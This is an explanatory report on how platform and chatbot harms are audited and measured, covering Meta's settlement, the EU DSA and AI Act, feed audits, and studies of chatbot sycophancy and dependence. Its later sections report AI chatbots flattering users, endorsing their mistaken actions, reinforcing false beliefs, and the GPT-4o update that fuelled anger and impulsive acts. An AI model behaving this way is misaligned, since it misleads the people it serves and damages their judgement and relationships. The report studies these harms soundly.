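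Meta has had outside assessors before. Under a 2012 order from the US Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to commission an assessment of its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that the privacy controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. In December 2015, during that period, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. The states' auditor has better access and a less dependent position, but its remit also has limits:

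- The auditor checks whether Meta keeps its promises, which is different from checking whether teenagers are better off. Meta could show every required prompt to pause and get a clean report, even if the prompts reduced use as little as TikTok's did.
- It does not investigate past events, so it will not establish what Meta's managers knew or whether Project Mercury's method was sound.
- Its access covers only "nonprivileged" material, according to JURIST. If staff route research through lawyers and the privilege claim holds, the auditor may never see it.
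- It can recommend changes to the prompts to pause, but Meta does not have to make them.
- The agreement bans misleading claims about safety, but the ban lies outside the audit. If Meta announced that its night block had halved late-night use, the person best placed to check would have no duty to do so.

Olaizola Rosenblat adds that the agreement is temporary, relies on Meta's own definitions of important terms and does not require detailed public disclosure. Parents who think Meta has broken the agreement cannot sue under it. *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (Scientific American, 2026) describes a foundation that will study teenagers' well-being online. Its work may provide some of the missing research on harm.

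About two months after the settlement, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass stronger protections for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

### The EU's yearly cycle

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to look for harm whether or not anyone has sued them. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Four of its articles form a cycle:

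1. Under Article 34, the platform assesses the serious risks of its service every year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. It must consider children, mental well-being and the design of its recommender system.
2. Under Article 35, it takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks.
3. Under Article 37, it hires an independent firm every year to audit its compliance. It then has a month to adopt the firm's recommendations or give reasons for refusing.
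4. Under Article 40, it gives data to regulators and to researchers they have approved.

The duty to assess a feature before launch has already led TikTok to withdraw one from the EU. In April 2024 TikTok introduced a programme in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risks first. TikTok suspended the programme within days and in August promised never to bring it back in the EU. The Commission did not have to prove that the rewards had made anyone use the app compulsively, which could have taken years.

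The audit is a weaker part of the cycle. The platform chooses and pays the audit firm, although the Act forbids fees that depend on the result, and the firm can't sell the platform other services for a year before or after the audit. The law also doesn't define how large a reduction in lost sleep would make a measure "effective", so an auditor can more easily check that a risk assessment exists than whether it is right. Publication is slow too. The first platforms finished their assessments around August 2023, but the public didn't see them until November 2024. X changed one of its weights four times in about four months. At that rate, the weight would change about 15 times before the public saw the assessment.

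Researchers could learn more from data that platforms do not publish, which they have been able to apply for since 29 October 2025. They apply to a national regulator, usually Ireland's because Meta and TikTok have their European headquarters there. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. The platform can object on grounds such as security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide what the researchers need.

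The Commission's rules list A/B test results as an example of data that researchers might request. This could give researchers access to the thousands of experiments that companies rarely publish. However, they can obtain only what a company has measured, so they can't learn about sleep from a test that recorded only watch time.

Companies have also resisted the simpler duty to let researchers study public posts. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made requesting access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

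### Where the addictive design cases stand

The Commission's cases on addictive design have reached preliminary findings, which are formal accusations that a company can answer before a final decision. In February 2026 it objected to TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission thinks a constant supply of new videos could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

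In July the Commission brought similar accusations against Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* that the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and endless scrolling, and that the fine could reach $12 billion.

On 6 November, the Commission issued a further finding against TikTok that directly concerned its recommender system. A user who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image may get more and more of them, which the Commission calls a "rabbit hole". The Commission found failures under both Article 34 and Article 35 (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems, but the Commission says the company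 neither analysed them properly nor put suitable safeguards in place (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). EU officials told reporters this was the first time they had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system.

The remedies EU regulators want would change the objective of TikTok's video feeds. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) lists three: giving more weight to the preferences users state, not relying on viewing time, and making controls easier to find. TikTok says the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users already have direct control.

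Dropping viewing time would remove a signal that may reward compulsive use. Using people's stated preferences is less certain to prevent rabbit holes, because a girl with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more dieting videos. TikTok would still need to limit such videos whatever a user requests.

The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024 and 33 months later had still not decided whether the design was illegal. The company has a right to defend itself, which takes part of that time, but a user who was 13 when the investigation began would now be 15 or 16.

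### Monitoring duties in the AI Act

Another European law, the AI Act, requires the kind of monitoring that drug companies do, but mostly for other products. Article 72 requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to plan how it will collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses loan applicants, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

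Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it finds a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and usually no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of essential services such as electricity.

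Social media feeds are not on the high-risk list. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the largest platforms' recommender systems, but negotiators left them out of the final law. Even if feeds were on the list, the incident reports required by Article 73 would miss slow, widespread harms such as lost sleep.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Monitoring and incident reporting depend on a system's high-risk status, so in practice they are delayed too. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind leading chatbots, to track and report serious incidents.

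### Test accounts

Outsiders can examine a feed without the company's permission by creating accounts and recording what the feed shows them. In a typical audit, some accounts simulate an interest, such as sad videos, by lingering on those videos and skipping the rest. Other accounts watch every video for the same length of time. Reviewers or software then classify the videos shown to each group, and the difference between the groups is the feed's response to the interest.

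In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok. One lingered on videos about sadness, and after about 36 minutes, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression. TikTok responded that bots do not behave like people, who have many interests.

Amnesty International, a human rights organisation, ran a similar test with partners in 2023, using accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States. After five to six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were on that subject and potentially harmful, about ten times the rate for accounts without that interest. The Commission's November findings closely match this research, according to Dittmer (2026), who writes for Amnesty's side of the argument in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media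 Design Change?*

These audits are good evidence of what a feed can show a user with a strong, narrow interest. They can't show how many teenagers have such a feed, or whether it harms their sleep or makes them depressed. TikTok's objection is also reasonable, because an account that lingers on every sad video and skips everything else will get a more extreme feed than a teenager who also likes football.

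A better design has bots repeat the viewing histories of real users, as Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues did on YouTube in a 2024 study. At a certain point, one bot kept copying the user while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan on average, especially when they had copied a heavy consumer of partisan content. The users' own choices therefore explained more of their partisan viewing than the algorithm did. This shows how easily researchers using simple bots could blame an algorithm for what users would have chosen anyway, though the study covered only politics on YouTube, so it does not rule out a problem with TikTok's handling of videos about depression.

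### Using the companies' own experiments

The Global Partnership on AI, an international body set up by governments, proposed a way round these limits. In *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance*, Knott, Hannah and colleagues (2021) reviewed the outside research on recommender systems. Some studies reported significant harm, some found only small effects and some found none. Knott and colleagues argued that no outside method properly tested whether recommender systems caused these effects.

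Companies can measure their algorithms' effects with A/B tests, so Knott and colleagues proposed that governments ask a company to add measures of harm to the tests it already runs. The company would report the effects of its algorithm without revealing how the algorithm works or handing over users' data. The proposal wouldn't change what users see, because the company would run the tests anyway. The researchers chose terrorist and violent extremist content as the first subject because companies and governments already cooperate on it. New Zealand's government invited one company to take part.

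Outside researchers can run some experiments without a platform's cooperation. In one such experiment, published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. Showing people fewer hostile political posts made them feel about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale. But browser extensions don't work inside phone apps, where teenagers do most of their scrolling, and few volunteers would keep one installed for a year.

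The proposal's larger weakness is that it depends on an invitation, so a company that expects an unwelcome result can decline. A small country may also have too few users to detect rare harms by survey. Detecting a rise from 3.0% to 3.1% takes about 928,000 answers across the two groups, which is more than one in six New Zealanders. Several countries could pool their answers, or look for larger effects in the groups most at risk.

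A regulator with legal powers could require a large platform to add two or three questions about users' sleep and sense of control to a holdout experiment it already runs. The company would still run the experiment, but the regulator would set the wording of the questions, the length of the experiment and the publication date before anyone saw a result. This would cost little and remove the company's easiest ways of avoiding bad results.

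### Questions for judging a check

- Who chose the checkers, and can the company reject or replace them?
- Can they see raw data and unfinished studies, including research that passed through the legal department?
- Do they measure harm to people, or only whether the promised features exist?
- What result would count as a failure, and did anyone write it down beforehand?
- If they find a problem, who can force the company to fix it, and by what date?
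- Will the public see enough evidence to dispute a favourable report?

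## Applying the same checks to chatbots

More than a billion people now use chatbots, and many of them ask for advice on their health, work and relationships. Most of the research on side effects has focused on sycophancy and emotional dependence. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this is inaccurate or against their interests. Users are emotionally dependent when they feel they need the chatbot and are distressed without it. Both side effects can be pleasant at the time, so a company that trains its chatbot on users' immediate approval may unintentionally reward them.

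### How approval enters the objective

A chatbot's objective is harder to write down than a feed's ranking formula. The company first trains a language model on a large amount of text, then on examples of good replies. In the later reinforcement learning stage, the model writes replies to prompts, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company chooses how much weight each signal gets.

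Suppose a user describes a quarrel with her sister that was mostly her own fault. Software scores a candid reply 0.8 for quality and a flattering one 0.7. It also predicts that 50% of users would give the candid reply a thumbs-up, compared with 70% for the flattering one. Each reply's total reward is its quality score plus a weight times its predicted share of thumbs-ups.

| Weight on thumbs-ups | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
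|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.40 |

Once the weight passes 0.5, training favours flattery. A single weight can have a similar effect in a feed, as Facebook's weight on comments did. Users give a thumbs-up within moments of reading a reply, before they know whether the advice was any good. It may therefore be no safer a signal than a click, even though it records what people say they like rather than what holds their attention.

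Feeds and chatbots also differ in ways that matter for safety. A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write flattery to fit the user's situation. A feed also keeps adjusting to each user's clicks, while much of a chatbot's behaviour changes only when the company releases a new version. One badly chosen weight can therefore affect everyone's conversations at once, including those of people who never rate a reply. However, releasing in versions also gives the company a clear point at which to test and lets it go back to an old version.

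User approval can also reward responses that encourage dependence. Someone who asks what to text a partner may prefer a finished message to a question about what they want to say. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this pattern in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They flagged conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, to moral judgements that were not their own, or to actions against their values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

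The ratings also depended on whether people noticed the harm. Users who adopted a false belief during a conversation rated the conversation above average, while those who acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, and often regretted it, rated theirs well below average. Companies can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find advice that users recognise as bad, but not delusions that users still hold.

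Companies often train chatbots on the output of a preference model, software that predicts which reply people would prefer, instead of using ratings directly. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to pick one. The replies it picked were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as replies picked at random. The prompts were artificial, but the result suggests that general training in honesty doesn't reliably discourage this behaviour.

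### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in less than a year. The next update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

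Before release, the combined model generally did well in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the test results, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

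The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. The new version of ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

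The measurement step failed. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured it. The A/B test recorded thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are similar to the signal the model had just been trained on, so a flattering model was bound to score well.

Measuring sycophancy would have taken little work. If 10% of the old version's replies were sycophantic and 15% of the new version's were, reviewers could reliably detect the difference by grading about 680 replies from each version, according to the formula for A/B tests. OpenAI also had no prewritten rule for what to do if testers were uneasy but the numbers were good.

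Afterwards the company added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned to have volunteers try some models before release and to announce even small updates. These changes directly address the April failure but are less suited to catching emotional dependence, which may take months to develop and which testers can't notice in a short session.

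OpenAI's first statement also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That could still reward dependence, as a retention target could, because someone who depends on a chatbot may be satisfied with it.

The update lasted only a few days because the flattery was so obvious that users made fun of it. Users might have mistaken milder flattery for politeness.

### What one flattering conversation does

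*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured milder flattery in 11 leading models. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all by writers the forum had judged to be at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

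In one of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers instructed half the chatbots to endorse what the person had done and half to disapprove. People who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and said they were more likely to come back.

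In the other two experiments, participants read a reply to an invented quarrel, and those who read an endorsing reply were 28% and 21% less willing to repair it. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but telling them that a human had written it made no significant difference to these effects, so labelling AI advice probably won't protect anyone.

Some of the difference may come from the disapproving replies, because the experiments had no neutral version. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than the neutral one did. The two papers measured different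 outcomes, so they don't contradict each other. But a sycophantic chatbot may be worse mainly in comparison with a friend who would have told the user to apologise.

### What happens over weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the most informative longer trial. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral chatbot, a chatbot that challenged their views, or no chatbot. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal topics over three weeks, many involving a doubtful decision such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

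| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact (out of 7) | 5.51 against 5.70 |
| How much more understood people felt by other people than by the chatbot | 0.13 points against 0.56 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |

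The difference in satisfaction is 0.20 standard deviations. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, about 4.6% of the sycophantic group would fall below a level that only 3% of the neutral group falls below. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. They suggest that being understood without effort makes conversation with friends seem like hard work. People did not withdraw from their friends over the three weeks, but whether they would over several years is unknown.

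Outside researchers could run this trial because companies sell access to their models. With that access, researchers can change a chatbot's behaviour and assign the versions at random, which they can't do with Instagram's feed. The trial lost some realism because participants were paid, picked their topics from a list of 16, and talked to a chatbot that forgot each conversation.

MIT and OpenAI ran the largest published trial in which an AI laboratory took part. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or free conversation. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before this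 collaboration.

Participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but they spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or a holiday. At equal amounts of use, people who used voice mode were less dependent on ChatGPT than people who typed. People assigned personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any topic. All these differences were small. The voice difference is also hard to interpret because people assigned to voice mode chose to talk for longer, so comparing people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment.

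The most widely noticed finding was that the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after accounting for how they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and people having a bad month may have turned to ChatGPT more. The trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours, because its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

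Advice also has effects outside the conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the researchers followed up after two weeks, and that the share was 60% for serious personal problems with high-stakes recommendations. The paper also reports that the advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with a casual conversation.

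People do not follow advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which they mostly rejected moral advice that came with bad reasons. Still, a product has a lot of influence when three quarters of its users say they follow its suggestions, even if the average effect on their well-being is close to zero.

Chatbots have benefits, and a redesign could remove them along with the harm. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper by researchers at Google, cites studies in which chatbots relieved loneliness and anxiety, and one in which practising a difficult conversation made people more confident when they had it. Chatbots may help most where people find it shameful to seek treatment. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than to the neutral one, though over three weeks their general mood was no different. The evidence of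 harm therefore concerns people's judgement and their satisfaction with others, rather than their overall happiness.

### What the logs show

People tell chatbots how they feel, so a chatbot company can search its logs for signs of harm that a social media company would need a survey to find. A video app's logs, for example, record that someone was awake at two in the morning, but not how they felt.

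EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025 for a typical week: 0.15% of users had conversations that showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

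That figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have been safer because they had somewhere to turn. If the software wrongly flagged only one user in 1,000, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI warned that these conversations are hard to detect and measure.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, using Claude to classify them. They found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. In such a conversation, Claude might agree with a user that their colleagues and the government were conspiring against them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind daily. About one in 300 of the conversations in the study involved a severely vulnerable user.

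The risk was concentrated in certain subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for one of the three kinds of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of use, so the overall average understates the risk for people who ask about relationships or lifestyle.

In 0.048% of the conversations, or roughly 720, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. In another 0.018%, people had acted on Claude's advice in a way that seemed to go against their values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted. Some regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, since most people with regrets don't return to tell the chatbot.

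These estimates are rough. On a four-level scale, more than 95% of Claude's classifications were within one level of a human reviewer's, but random guesses would be that close at least half the time. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not follow a person over time. In a separate sample of rated conversations, the flagged share rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the rise came from newer models, a change in who gives ratings, or people's growing willingness to confide in Claude.

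### The case against "alignment myopia"

If the Google researchers are right, the problem behind the GPT-4o update is common to most chatbots. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* uses "alignment myopia" to mean that developers train AI on what people prefer now and neglect what happens to them later. Developers mostly train on ratings of single replies, assuming that the replies people like also benefit them. The researchers list evidence against this assumption concerning people's thinking skills, relationships, emotions and sense of who they are. In one year-long study, cancer specialists who used AI worked faster at first but gradually lost some of their expertise.

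They think training a chatbot on written principles instead of ratings helps only partly, because developers still tend to apply the principles to one reply at a time. A reassuring reply may be harmless once but keep someone from calling a friend the hundredth time. They want developers to train and test chatbots using evidence from whole conversations and from months of use.

The strongest support for the argument is that people repeatedly prefer chatbots that seem to serve them worse. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt understood rather than because they thought its advice was more useful. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. The best trials ran for only weeks and found no general decline in well-being.

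The Google researchers admit several difficulties:

- **Scale.** Diaries and repeated surveys are slow and expensive, while training needs a huge number of scores.
- **Cause.** Someone who uses a chatbot for a year also changes jobs, falls ill or moves house, so it is hard to trace an effect to one behaviour of the model.
- **Timing.** Results usually arrive after developers have finished the model, and rarely influence the next one.
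- **Values.** People and cultures disagree about what a good life is, and something that benefits one person may cost others.
- **Paternalism.** A company that overrides what users prefer is deciding what is good for them.

Companies can largely settle the question of cause by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot, provided they keep both running for long enough. Paternalism is a more serious objection, since adults are entitled to prefer a kind chatbot to a blunt one. But Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "honest". Those participants believed they were getting an honest opinion, so they had not chosen flattery over honesty. A more candid chatbot would give them the honesty they thought they were already getting.

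Letting each user choose a personality would avoid paternalism but might change little, because many people picked the sycophantic version. Personal settings may add to the problem. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this was generally true.

### What the laboratories measure

AI laboratories publish a safety report, usually called a system card, with each important new model. For long-term effects, the most useful thing to report would be how people's lives change after months of using the model. The measures OpenAI has described mostly assess the model's replies instead.

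In October 2025, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that replies falling short of its standard became 65% to 80% less common. The share of replies that met the standard rose from 27% to 92% on test prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% on those about suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also said it would include emotional dependence and mental health in its safety tests for later models.

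These are large improvements in something worth measuring, and they supply what the GPT-4o release lacked. But OpenAI set the standard and graded its own model, and a better reply to a test prompt does not show that a real person recovered, slept or called a friend. Single-prompt tests also miss harm that builds up over time. OpenAI has said it needs to improve safeguards in long conversations.

In a later project that is closer to the problem, OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not dependence. One reported result was that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This is reassuring for the product, but it is again a measure of approval.

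| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Graded replies to test prompts | Whether a new model handles a known danger better than the old one | What happens to people afterwards |
| Weekly share of users with signs of attachment or crisis | How common the signs are, and whether they are increasing | Whether the chatbot caused them |
| Classified conversations, as at Anthropic | Which subjects and behaviours carry most risk | The same person's next conversation |
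| A month-long trial, as at MIT and OpenAI | Effects that develop within weeks | Very heavy users, and effects that take longer |

None of these measures compares similar groups of people on two models for six months. A holdout group would do that, and a large chatbot company has more than enough users for one. Suppose OpenAI kept 0.5% of 800 million users, or 4 million people, on an older model. If the new model raised the share of users showing signs of emotional attachment from 0.15% to 0.165%, the company would need about 1.1 million people in each group to detect the increase, and it could do so from its logs without surveying anyone.

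The company should still survey some users, because logs don't record whether someone has stopped seeing friends. It could ask a few thousand people in each group about their sleep, their friendships and whether they could stop using ChatGPT if they wanted to. The older model would need the same protections for people in crisis as the new one.

Outsiders can run their own trials, but only a company can study its ordinary users at this scale. Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that governments should require companies to give researchers access to chatbot data now, instead of leaving plaintiffs to obtain it through lawsuits years later, as happened with social media. The most valuable data would be the results of long comparisons between models, and a regulator can require those only if a company has kept a comparison group.
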